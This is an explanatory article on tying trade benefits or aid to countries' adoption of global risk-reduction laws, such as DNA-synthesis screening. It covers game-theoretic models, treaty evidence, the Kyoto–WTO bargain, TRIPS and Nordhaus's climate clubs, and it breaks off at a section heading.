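# Tying trade and aid to national compliance with global risk-reduction rules: issue linkage and conditionality in international agreements

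## What it means to tie trade or aid to another treaty

Governments often make a benefit in one field depend on what another government does in another. A rich country may charge lower tariffs on goods from a poorer country that has ratified labour treaties, or a lender may hold back part of a loan until the borrower passes an anti-corruption law. This is called issue linkage. Governments have used it for human rights, the environment and arms control, and some writers now propose using it to get countries to adopt laws against existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

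### The free-rider problem

A country that passes a safety law bears the burden of it, but other countries share the protection. For example, a law can require companies that make DNA to order to check each order for the sequences of dangerous pathogens. The checks take staff, slow delivery and send some customers elsewhere. The law lowers the risk of an engineered pandemic for every country, including those without one. Economists call this kind of benefit a global public good, and they call it free riding when a country enjoys the benefit and leaves the burden to others.

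Suppose 100 countries face the same danger. A screening law would cost the country that passes it $10 million a year and reduce the danger for all 100, a benefit worth $1 million a year to each. The world would gain $100 million for $10 million, but the country that passed the law would be $9 million worse off. More generally, a law that costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* countries is worth having if *nb* > *c*, but a government that counts only its own country's interest will pass it only if *b* > *c*. If only the first condition holds, the government has an incentive to free ride. If trading partners offer a tariff cut worth *t* only to countries that have the law, the government gains from passing it when *b* + *t* > *c*. In this example, a tariff cut worth $12 million a year would leave the country $3 million ahead.

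The calculation assumes that the partners can tell whether a country has done what it promised, and that they will withhold the tariff cut from a country without the law, even though this may reduce their own trade too.

Holdouts can do damage out of proportion to their share of the market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 article on screening laws, warns that unregulated DNA providers anywhere can become safe havens, because a customer refused under one country's rules can order from another country. The article favours binding rules for all states but predicts that consensus on new obligations will be hard to reach in the present political climate.

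A government can shut other countries out of trade, but not out of the benefits of a safer world. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018), a survey of the economic literature, describes the basic idea of linkage as joining cooperation on public goods, where free riding is severe, to cooperation on "club goods", whose benefits members can largely keep from outsiders.

### Linkage, conditionality and their neighbours

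Issue linkage means making outcomes in one policy area depend on what a state does in another. Conditionality is a narrower practice in which a government or lender grants, keeps or withdraws a benefit depending on whether the recipient meets stated policy conditions. Positive conditionality gives an extra benefit for compliance, and negative conditionality takes away an existing benefit after a breach. The European Union uses both in its tariff preferences for developing countries. It can withdraw the preferences from a country that violates the conventions on forced labour, and through GSP+ it gives further tariff cuts to vulnerable countries that ratify and apply listed conventions.

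The term "conditionality" is used in different ways. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi 2001) treats it as a legal principle for how agreements relate to one another, under which cooperation in one area is a condition for cooperation in another. The alternatives are separation, which forbids states to use sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in another, and open rules, which let states choose whether to combine issues. Such a principle binds every member. In aid and tariff preferences, however, the state with the money or the market usually sets the condition for the state that needs access to it, and this causes much of the resentment of conditionality.

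A plain side payment is cash given in exchange for a policy, as when a rich state pays a poorer neighbour a lump sum to close a risky laboratory. Governments could in principle settle many problems this way, but Conconi notes that they rarely do. Linking issues can substitute for cash. In a master's dissertation, *The scope of international agreements*, Vaaßen (2022) traces this idea to the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett, who argued in 1979 that states unable to pay each other directly can even out their gains by adding a second issue to the deal.

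A general economic sanction restricts trade or finance with a named target to change its conduct. It typically follows from a political decision about that one case, not from a standing rule that any state could read in advance. Sanctions on Iran are the familiar example, but they also show that sanctions and issue linkage can be hard to separate. *Extraterritorial trade sanctions* (Janeba, 2023) describes how the 2015 agreement with Iran lifted trade sanctions in exchange for control of its nuclear work, which made the sanctions part of a linked bargain. The United States later threatened to cut foreign firms off from American business partners or freeze their American assets if they dealt with Iran. European firms gave up the Iranian market because the American one was larger and more attractive, so this kind of leverage depends on having a market that firms don't want to lose.

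Technical assistance helps a state that is willing to comply but lacks the means. The Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, channels support through a fund, the Global Environment Facility, to countries that have trouble carrying out their commitments. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, cite this support as one of the positive incentives that treaties offer. Assistance becomes conditional if the donor would stop it when the recipient breaks a promise.

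### Three kinds of linkage

The economist Giovanni Maggi sorted the literature in a 2016 handbook chapter, and both Conconi and Vaaßen follow his classification.

- **Enforcement linkage** means punishing a breach of one agreement by withdrawing cooperation under another. A country that exceeded its emissions limit under a climate treaty would, for example, lose tariff cuts that it enjoyed under a trade treaty.
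- **Negotiation linkage** means bargaining over two issues together, so that concessions on one pay for concessions on the other. In the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments had to accept most of the package as a whole, with rules on investment and intellectual property alongside the tariff cuts.
- **Participation linkage** means using trade or another benefit to induce states to join an agreement in a different area. It usually takes the form of a clause in one agreement that penalises countries for staying out of the other.

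Economists model enforcement linkage with repeated games, negotiation linkage with bargaining games, and participation linkage with games of coalition formation. A single scheme can combine types of linkage. For example, a tariff preference that a country earns by ratifying a convention and loses by violating it works as participation linkage before ratification and as enforcement linkage afterwards.

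Although linked agreements interest theorists, agreements that keep to one issue are far more common, partly because they are easier to negotiate. Vaaßen reports an argument by Henrik Horn and Petros Mavroidis about a trade agreement and an environmental agreement that each present four combinations of strategies. Negotiators who keep the two apart have eight combinations to consider, while those who merge them have sixteen. Merging also means that specialists in one subject must bargain alongside specialists in another, with gaps in what each side knows. Maggi thought that the argument that linkage makes negotiation harder still needed empirical testing.

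### What a condition can demand

"Compliance" covers at least four different things, and a condition can ask for any of them. DNA screening again serves as the example.

| What the condition demands | In the screening case | What an outside monitor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and ratifying a treaty | The government signs a screening convention and the legislature ratifies it | A public list of parties |
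| Passing a national law | A statute obliges DNA makers to screen orders | The text, and whether it reaches every provider |
| Applying the law | Inspectors place decoy orders and fine firms that fill them | Budgets, inspection records, court cases, visits |
| Achieving the result | Dangerous sequences do not reach people who would misuse them | Mostly the absence of events that are rare in any case |

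Even the top row contains two steps. Bernauer and colleagues explain that the negotiating government signs to express its consent to the text, and ratification then makes the treaty binding on the country.

A donor that wants a test that is easy to apply and hard to dispute will tend to choose one from the upper rows, but those tests are also the easiest to pass without changing anything. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of that treaty's influence on child mortality and vaccination, notes that many countries ratify human rights treaties sincerely, but others may ratify to join an international organisation or avoid criticism, with no intention of keeping their commitments. Ratifying a treaty or passing a law without applying it is compliance on paper. A tariff cut that depends on ratification alone gives countries another reason to comply only on paper.

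Rewarding results has its own problems. A government can pass a sound law, apply it honestly and still fail because one smuggler got through, and it will reasonably resent losing its exports over that. Another may do nothing for a decade and avoid disaster by luck. When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe from ever happening, luck and success look almost the same from outside. Application of the law is therefore the most sensible target in most cases, but it requires the most intrusive monitoring, and a poor state may fall short for lack of laboratories and inspectors even if it is willing to comply.

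### The most-favoured-nation rule

World trade law limits a government's freedom to use tariff cuts as rewards. The first article of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the WTO now administers, contains the most-favoured-nation rule. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) summarises the rule as requiring each member to give the best treatment it gives any country's products "immediately and unconditionally" to the like products of all other members. If a member cuts its tariff on one country's cotton shirts from 12% to 5%, every other member can claim the 5% rate as well. The rule also covers regulations on imports and exports, and internal taxes on imported goods.

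The most-favoured-nation rule makes it hard to link trade to safety because it requires members to extend tariff cuts to one another unconditionally. A country cannot reward another member for passing a screening law with a tariff rate that every member can already claim, and charging a higher rate to members without the law would be discrimination that the rule forbids. A conditional trade benefit therefore needs an exception. Indian Economic Service's *Most-favoured-nation (MFN)* explains that there is one for free trade agreements, whose members may keep lower tariffs within the group. Another is the Enabling Clause of 1979, which permits richer countries to give developing countries better treatment without extending it to everybody else. A tariff below the one that other trading partners pay is called a trade preference. The recipient gains only from the difference between the two rates,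 so a preference loses value whenever the general tariff falls.

GATT also allows some trade restrictions for non-trade purposes. Article XX covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions, and Article XXI covers essential security interests. It is much less clear whether either article would permit a tariff on a country for refusing to pass a law on some catastrophic risk. Aid does not raise this problem, because the rule concerns trade and donors may choose whom to help.

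About 72% of world goods trade still takes place on most-favoured-nation terms, according to WTO figures cited in Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10 pct lower* (2026). The WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, said at the launch of the organisation's report that the share had been 80% two years earlier (冯, 2026, *WTO报告推演三种未来情景*, Yicai). Around the start of October 2026, the United States directly challenged the most-favoured-nation principle, arguing that unconditional treatment can keep countries from responding effectively to unfair and distortive trade practices (IANS, 2026, *US questions Most-Favoured-Nation cornerstone of global trade*).

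A weaker rule would remove a legal obstacle to linkage, but it probably wouldn't help linkage much. A government that may raise tariffs for any reason can't easily persuade others that passing a particular law will keep its market open. States subject to linkage have more to lose from a weaker rule. Staiger argued that predictable rules matter most to smaller economies, which are often the weaker party when two governments bargain on the basis of power.

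### What the record of treaties shows

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review and meta-analysis of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They screened about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies, of which 82, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to pool. In a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Some may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may seek diplomatic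 rewards for signing and face few consequences afterwards.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within drafters' control that showed potential to make a treaty more effective. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures showed no such association. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority, and added that trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. The team had announced comparisons by policy area and by enforcement in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely to have found the pattern by trying many comparisons and keeping one. However, the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, which is a broader definition than Poirier's.

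The review doesn't show that a safety treaty would work if states attached trade penalties to it. Governments decide which treaties get penalties and which treaties they join, and they may accept a court or a fine most readily where they already intend to comply. If so, a difference in compliance between treaties with and without penalties would reflect that willingness rather than the effect of the penalties. Poirier and Hoffman's examples of enforcement are financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Loss of market access under a separate agreement is a different instrument, and it also harms the country that imposes it.

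The success of trade treaties is even harder to apply to DNA screening. Each government in a tariff deal wants what the other side is giving and can withdraw its own concessions if the other cheats, which may be why formal enforcement made so little difference there. No government would stop checking its own DNA orders because a neighbour had failed to check theirs. Linkage is meant to supply the missing reciprocity by letting governments withdraw trade benefits instead. The review makes that idea more plausible but did not test it.

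Two details give further reason for caution about the results. Measured effects were larger when researchers evaluated a treaty at signing rather than at ratification or entry into force. Legal penalties can't easily explain an effect that comes before the treaty binds anyone. Poirier and Hoffman point to the social pressure of the negotiations, though governments may also sign when they are already about to change their policies. The team also converted each study's outcome to a z-statistic, which grows with both the amount of data and the size of the effect, so a modest effect in a huge set of trade figures can produce as high a z-statistic as a large effect in a small sample.

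Penalties might also change which countries join a treaty. Bernauer and colleagues tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced the number of ratifications, assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased it, and monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. This is mild evidence that penalties do not deter countries from joining. But the data include only treaties that governments managed to conclude, so they would miss any negotiation that broke up over the prospect of trade penalties. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardest problems may never be negotiated or may end in talks that produce no treaty.

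## Punishing a breach of one agreement through another, and bargaining over both at once

No higher authority can force governments to keep a treaty, so an agreement between them is likely to last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Enforcement linkage uses the penalty from one agreement to enforce another. This can make a weak agreement last, but it can also cause the failure of one that worked well by itself.

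### The condition for a self-enforcing agreement

Suppose two governments deal with each other year after year, and one of them considers cheating. Cheating brings it a one-off gain, *G*. The partner notices, stops cooperating the following year and never resumes, which costs the cheating government *L* in every later year. (If the partner notices late, the threat is weaker.) Governments care less about next year than about this one, so let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next year. It counts the first year's loss as *dL*, the second as *d*²*L*, the third as *d*³*L*, and the whole series adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*) times *L*. The government therefore keeps the agreement if

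*G* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *L*

The same condition can be written as *d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*), which gives the minimum patience needed to sustain an agreement. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, derive this threshold for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Their *d* is the probability that the game continues for another round. Similarly, a government that expects to lose office soon has less reason to fear retaliation.

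This example sets *d* at 0.6, so the factor *d*/(1 − *d*) is 1.5 and a loss of 6 every year weighs as much as a one-off loss of 9. The gains and losses below are for a hypothetical trade agreement and a hypothetical rule on some catastrophic risk, such as a duty to screen DNA orders.

| Agreement | One-off gain from cheating | Loss per year afterwards | Loss × 1.5 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
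| Trade alone | 4 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Risk rule alone | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Both, linked | 9 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| Trade alone, larger temptation | 8 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Both, linked, larger temptation | 13 | 8 | 12 | No |

Under the trade agreement, cheating gains a government 4 and the threatened loss is 9, which exceeds the gain by 5. Under the risk rule, the gain is 5 and the threatened loss is 3, which falls short by 2. If each partner treats a breach of either agreement as a breach of both, a government that cheats on one might as well cheat on both. It would then gain 9 and lose 12, so it keeps both promises. The loss of 3 under the risk rule may be an overestimate, because a country has little reason to drop its own screening when a neighbour does. If that loss were zero, the gain and loss from cheating on both would each be 9, so the linked agreement would only just hold, and trade would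 supply all the deterrence.

The last two rows change only the gain from cheating on trade, which rises from 4 to 8, perhaps because an election is near and a powerful industry wants protection. The trade agreement still holds on its own, since a government that cheats gains 8 and loses 9. But that leaves only 1 to spare, and the risk rule still needs 2 more to hold. Under linkage, a government gains 13 and loses 12 by breaking both agreements, so it breaks both, and the countries lose a trade agreement they would have kept without linkage. Montez and colleagues remark that a casual reader of the literature could miss this danger.

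The governments could avoid the collapse by keeping trade separate until the temptation passes, or by linking a milder risk rule that falls short by no more than 1. Both remedies need some discretion, which members keep if the treaty allows them to punish across agreements but lose if it obliges them to.

Linking two identical agreements achieves nothing. Two copies of the risk rule give 10 against 6, which fails just as 5 against 3 did. Two copies of the original trade agreement give 8 against 18, which holds, but so did each copy alone. Linkage doubles both sides of the inequality, so a government needs as much patience as before. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) established this in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* for firms that collude in several markets. In Conconi's restatement for governments, the result requires that the countries are alike, the issues are alike, and what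 happens on one issue does not affect the value of the other. Since then, theorists of linkage have mostly studied what happens when one of those assumptions fails.

### Moving enforcement power and creating it

In the third row of the table, linkage used the trade agreement's unused deterrence to enforce the risk rule. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls this slack enforcing power. When governments value two issues separately, linkage can move the slack from one issue to the other but can't increase the total.

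Such a transfer can also be worthwhile when countries differ. Suppose country A would gain 5 by breaking a fisheries agreement and then lose 2 a year, while country B would gain 2 and then lose 6 a year. On river pollution the positions are reversed. With *d* = 0.6, a loss of 2 a year is worth 3 today, so A breaks the fisheries agreement and B breaks the river agreement, each to gain 5. Once the two agreements are linked, each country would gain 7 by breaking both but lose 12, so it keeps both. Spagnolo describes this as trading cooperation on some issues for cooperation on others.

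Linkage creates new enforcement power in Spagnolo's model when the issues are substitutes, meaning that success on one makes success on the other less valuable. A government that cheats on both then gains less than the sum of the two separate gains, and if it loses cooperation on both, it loses more than the sum of the two separate losses. For example, suppose cheating on either issue alone brings a gain of 5 and a discounted loss of 4.5, so neither agreement holds by itself. If cheating on both brings a gain of 9 and a discounted loss of 10, the linked agreement holds. Spagnolo (1999), in *On interdependent supergames*, had already shown that firms whose markets are substitutes in this sense may sustain collusion in every market even when they could not sustain it in any one market alone.

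If the issues are complements, a government gains more from cheating on both at once than it would gain in total from cheating on each separately. It can cheat on both whether or not the agreements are linked, so linkage usually does no harm here either. Spagnolo finds an exception when independent agencies run the two policies. The agencies can't plan a joint breach, but linkage removes that protection if it forces the government to take back control of both policies. Otherwise, countries in his model do best under one agreement covering everything, and a rule against linking issues only makes them worse off. But the model leaves out the costs of bureaucracy and complexity.

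Moving enforcement power from trade to a safety rule can also raise tariffs, which the table doesn't show. The table treats the trade agreement as either holding or failing, so its slack has no other use. Real tariffs can go up or down by degrees. Two governments that have already cut tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation will support have no slack left, and if they use part of that threat to protect a safety rule, they must accept higher tariffs. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, analyses this with two identical countries that set tariffs and also tax a polluting industry. If the policies are independent, as tariffs on cars and rules on whaling are, linkage strengthens cooperation on one and weakens it on the other. When the countries start out nearer to their ideal on tariffs than on environmental policy, they end up with stricter environmental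 policy and higher tariffs. Limão notes that those who lose from the higher tariffs may vote linkage down even if the country as a whole would gain.

Limão also finds that both policies can improve when a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more attractive. Cheating on both agreements means raising the tariff and cutting the tax. Here the two moves work against each other, so a government gains less from breaching both agreements together than the combined gains from breaching each alone. This requires that the pollution crosses borders, that governments care about it a good deal, and that the industries competing with imports have little political power. A tariff expands those industries, and a larger industry gains more from a tax cut, so a government that listens to them finds cheating on both more tempting. Limão adds that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement power for poor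 countries, which may give the pollution less weight.

Ederington (2002), in *Trade and Domestic Policy Linkage in International Agreements*, is more sceptical, finding that linking the enforcement of trade and domestic policy brings no benefit if the penalty for cheating is a permanent return to uncooperative policies. The model assumes that pollution stays inside the country that produces it and that countries harm one another only by shifting trade prices. The result would count against using tariffs to enforce a rule on factory noise, for example. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can cross borders, so a law to prevent such escapes meets the first of Limão's conditions. It probably does not meet the rest when the penalty is a tariff on shirts or steel, because such a tariff hardly changes what a government gains from laboratory safety. A general trade penalty for lacking a safety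 law would then mostly shift enforcement power from trade to safety, and countries should expect to give up some trade cooperation.

### Linked games in the laboratory

Montez and colleagues tested the theory on 436 students in Lausanne. Each student played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once, either with the same partner in both or with a different partner in each. Players who both cooperated earned 135 points apiece, and players who both cheated earned 60. Cheating on a cooperative partner earned 216 points in the harder game and 144 in the easier one. With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation in the harder game by itself if the chance of another round is at least 0.52. If they link the games, a chance of 0.375 is enough to sustain it in both. At a chance of 0.5, having a single partner should have made cooperation sustainable in the harder game.

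Average cooperation was about the same with one partner as with two, at 0.5 and at the other probabilities tested. But the students did link the games. Among those who had cooperated in both games and been cheated in one, 25% retaliated in both when they had a single partner, against 15% when they had two. Linkage led more pairs to cooperate fully but also led more to cheat on everything, and the two effects cancelled out. In a second experiment, the students played the harder game first and saw its result before playing the easier one, which in theory makes linkage much more powerful. Average cooperation again did not rise.

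*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) reports a British experiment with 316 students that included a group playing only one game. In the game where cooperation was more valuable, that group cooperated 78.6% of the time. Students who played two games cooperated 60.5% of the time if they had the same partner in both and 62.4% if they had different partners. Students with different partners had no strategic reason to link the games, yet their cooperation was almost as low, so linkage can't be the main cause of the drop. Handling two games at once seems to have made people less cooperative from the first round.

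These results weaken the assumption that linked punishment will steady a relationship just because it increases the penalty for cheating, although foreign ministries have more time and staff than students do, and much more at stake. The threat deters only if nobody carries it out too readily. Montez and colleagues mention theoretical work by Charles Thomas and Robert Willig in which partners can't observe each other's conduct clearly, and a mistaken accusation on one issue sets off punishment on all of them. A rule whose application is hard to inspect would produce many such mistakes.

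A linked punishment can also come from people outside the agreement. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) models a government that plays one game with foreign partners and another with groups at home. A breach abroad may cost the government cooperation at home, and a breach at home may cost it cooperation abroad, so strong credibility at one level makes up for weak credibility at the other. Lohmann also finds that, as with trade and the risk rule, the government does better under some conditions to keep the two games separate.

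### Bargaining over two issues at once

Negotiation linkage addresses the earlier problem of how to reach an agreement at all. Suppose a rich country would value a screening law in a poorer country at 10, and the law would cost the poorer country 4. The poorer country would value a tariff cut at 7, and the cut would cost the rich country 3. Neither government will make its concession for nothing. If they trade the law for the tariff cut, the rich country gains 7 and the poorer one gains 3.

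Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, wanted to show that linkage could serve both sides in this way, but they observed that most of the well-publicised proposals of their time looked like attempts by powerful countries to extend their dominance from one field into others. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that Tollison and Willett also stressed that linkage raises the costs of negotiating. In the example, a poorer country that had to spend more than 3 on the extra negotiations would be better off not taking part.

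Whether a linked deal is an exchange or an imposition depends on what happens if the weaker side refuses. If the rich country threatens to withdraw existing market access worth 7 unless the poorer country passes the law, the poorer country will pass it, because losing 4 is better than losing 7. The law, the market access and the signed treaty are the same as in an exchange, but the poorer country is worse off than if nobody had proposed anything. Governments that set conditions tend to describe them as an exchange, while governments that face them tend to fear an imposition.

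The order of the talks also affects bargaining power. In a model by the economist Brian Copeland, which Conconi summarises, countries that import pollution-intensive goods want to negotiate trade and the environment together. Countries that export those goods want a binding commitment to free trade first. Free trade leads the exporters to produce more and so pollute more, which strengthens their position when talks on pollution begin. A country with a large industry in some hazardous technology would have a similar reason to settle market access before negotiating safety.

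Linked bargains can also harm countries that take no part in them. Limão (2006), in *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block*, models a large country that gives a small one lower tariffs in return for cooperation on matters such as labour standards. If the large country cuts its ordinary tariff, the preference loses value and it can ask for less in return, so it has a reason to keep tariffs on everybody else high. In *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, Limão reviews research which found that the preferential agreements of the United States and the European Union held back their general tariff cuts in the Uruguay Round, though he says more work is needed to settle the question. A scheme that rewarded safety laws with tariff preferences would give the countries offering them the same incentive.

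### Russia, the Kyoto Protocol and the World Trade Organization

The best-known exchange of trade for environmental cooperation is probably the one between the European Union and Russia in 2004. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, could enter into force only when its members included industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not reach the threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. Russia wanted to join the WTO and needed the European Union's consent.

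In May 2004 the European Union and Russia agreed on terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Union had objected to Russia's low domestic gas prices as a subsidy to Russian industry, but it accepted a gradual increase. President Vladimir Putin said at the time that the Union's flexibility over the WTO would help the Kyoto Protocol's prospects in Russia. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn, and it entered into force in February 2005.

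The timing and Putin's words make it hard to believe that the two decisions were unrelated. But Russia could meet its Kyoto target without any new policy. The target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that level when Soviet industry collapsed. Russia also hoped to sell its surplus emission allowances. The European Union thus obtained a ratification that mattered a great deal to the treaty, but hardly any reduction in Russian emissions.

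Ratification is unusually easy to bargain for because it happens once, in public, and the other side can see at once whether it has been delivered. A bargain over a safety law that officials must apply every year would need a benefit that the side granting it could withdraw later. In 2004 the European Union consented to Russia's terms for joining the WTO, and it could not easily use that consent as leverage again. Russia joined in August 2012 and took on no emissions target for the second Kyoto period, which began in January 2013.

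### Intellectual property in the Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round required much greater changes from developing countries. Its agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, obliged WTO members to change their national laws and provide ways to enforce them. They had to grant patents lasting at least 20 years for medicines as well as other inventions, although India and several other developing countries had refused to patent medicines themselves. The main supporters were the United States, Europe and Japan, whose companies owned most of the valuable patents. In return, developing countries were to receive better access for their farm goods and an end to quotas on their textile and clothing exports.

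This exchange of concessions fits Tollison and Willett's theory, because each side gave way on a subject that the other cared about more. The requirement to accept the whole package stopped developing countries from taking the textile deal while rejecting the patent rules. It also made refusal riskier, because the United States and the European Community left the old GATT when they moved to the WTO. A country that rejected the package therefore risked losing the trade rights it already had with them, much like a country threatened with the withdrawal of existing market access.

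The concessions also took effect at different speeds. Most developing countries had until 2000 to apply TRIPS, with longer periods for the poorest and for some medicines. Importing countries could phase out textile quotas over ten years and leave about half of the trade concerned until the final day. Clothing exporters had good reason to feel that they had made their concessions before receiving what they were promised in return.

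TRIPS is nonetheless strong evidence that linkage can change national law. The United States won a WTO dispute against India in 1997 over India's handling of patent applications for medicines, and India amended its patent law in 1999. Enforcement relied on a detailed treaty text, a tribunal whose rulings could lead to trade sanctions, and drug companies that watched closely for breaches because they lost money from each one. DNA makers that screen their orders would have a similar motive to report foreign competitors that don't, but many other safety rules would have no industry with such a motive.

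The link between trade and patents works in both directions. Limão notes that Ecuador won permission to suspend its TRIPS obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the Union's restrictions on bananas. Ecuador's market was too small for a tariff to hurt Europe much, but copying European intellectual property might have. Ecuador settled the dispute without using the permission. Even so, enforcement linkage can give a weaker country a means of retaliation it would otherwise lack, provided the rules let both sides use it.

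Some opponents of linkage worried that adding new subjects would burden the trade system with disputes. Limão counted three times as many WTO disputes over non-trade issues between 1994 and 1999 as in the previous four years, mainly because of intellectual property. He thought it too early to tell whether the disputes would weaken cooperation on trade or fade as countries adjusted their laws.

### Whether linked bargains are reached and kept

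Famous cases are a poor guide to how often linkage works, because failed negotiations are less well documented. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected data on both failed and successful negotiations for military alliances between 1860 and 1945. He matched negotiations in which one side offered trade benefits with similar ones without such offers, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement. Matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data, so if governments made trade offers mainly to partners they already expected to win over, the true effect is smaller.

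*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) examines how linkage overcomes domestic resistance, using American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Japanese and European farmers fought hard against foreign competition, and talks about agriculture alone gave other groups little reason to oppose them. When an institution such as a GATT round tied agriculture to industrial goods, manufacturers stood to lose export markets if the farm talks failed, so they pressed their governments for a deal. This made Japan and Europe more likely to open their farm markets. Davis argues that the institution mattered because it made the link credible. A minister can't easily drop agriculture from a package that many governments have agreed to negotiate together.

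This mechanism could also work for safety laws. An exporter of machine tools has no reason to care about DNA screening, but it would if its tariff rate depended on its country's screening law. This is uncertain, though, because Davis studied links between two kinds of trade, and the same ministries and rules covered both.

There is less evidence on whether governments keep linked bargains. Poast suggests that trade offers help explain why earlier scholars found that states mostly honour their alliances, but this is an interpretation of their findings. A member that walks away from an alliance also loses the protection it provides, so most alliances probably resemble the trade agreement in the table more than the risk rule. They have a penalty of their own, which the added trade benefits make larger.

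## Penalties on countries that stay out: climate clubs and the ozone treaty

A government cannot break a treaty it never joined, so enforcement linkage has no effect on a country that stays out. Participation linkage gives such countries a reason to join by penalising them until they do.

Conconi credits the first formal model of this idea to the economist Scott Barrett, in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). In Barrett's model, a credible threat to stop trading with outsiders can bring every country into an agreement on a global public good, so members never have to carry it out. The threat works only with a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement binds nobody until enough countries have joined. This keeps early members from cutting off trade with most of the world when few others have joined. Conconi notes that Barrett took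 the sanctions as given and did not model how governments choose trade policies. The model therefore leaves open whether members would want to impose the penalty and how outsiders would respond.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, such as $25 a ton, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits. Members would charge a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from countries outside the club, whether or not producing the goods caused much pollution.

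Most earlier proposals were for carbon duties, which tax each import according to the emissions from making it. Nordhaus expected these to attract few members, because most emissions come from producing goods that are not exported. US coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions, for example, but the country exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. A uniform tariff instead applies to everything a non-member exports to members.

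A uniform tariff can also benefit the countries that impose it, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. When a large market charges a small tariff, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, and the lower prices can be worth more to the importing country than the trade it loses. Nordhaus illustrates the effect with the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries that has a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4%. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

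| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the club's tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion better off outside the club, but with them it is $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains by charging tariffs on countries still outside, and a smaller part comes from avoiding the tariffs itself. Without that $36.7 billion, the United States would still gain from joining, but only by $7.4 billion, and outsiders could wipe out that gain by retaliating with their own tariffs.

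Nordhaus assumes that penalized countries will not retaliate. His proposal includes "climate amendments" to international trade law that would permit the penalty tariff and forbid retaliation against it. Existing law would probably not allow such a tariff, and Nordhaus thought it better to change the rules openly than to rely on a strained reading of an existing exception.

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full participation, and at $50 a tariff of 5% secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not achieve full participation. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50, because at $100 most countries preferred to pay the tariff. The cost of cutting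 emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the trade penalty stays the same. The designers of a linked safety agreement would face a similar choice between a strict standard that few countries accept and a looser one that most do.

Countries would also fare very differently. Canada joined in 88% of the combinations with a tariff, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. South Africa's economy depends heavily on carbon, so it had to either make expensive cuts or lose trade, and it often ended up worse off than with no club. Nordhaus suggests exempting countries below a certain income level. He also presents the club as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warns that the danger to the trading system could outweigh the benefit.

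The results may not apply to a catastrophe with a threshold. Nordhaus notes that if damage became unlimited once emissions passed a certain level, many different groups of countries could keep emissions below that level. A club might then survive one member leaving, but not several countries joining and leaving at once.

### When outsiders can retaliate

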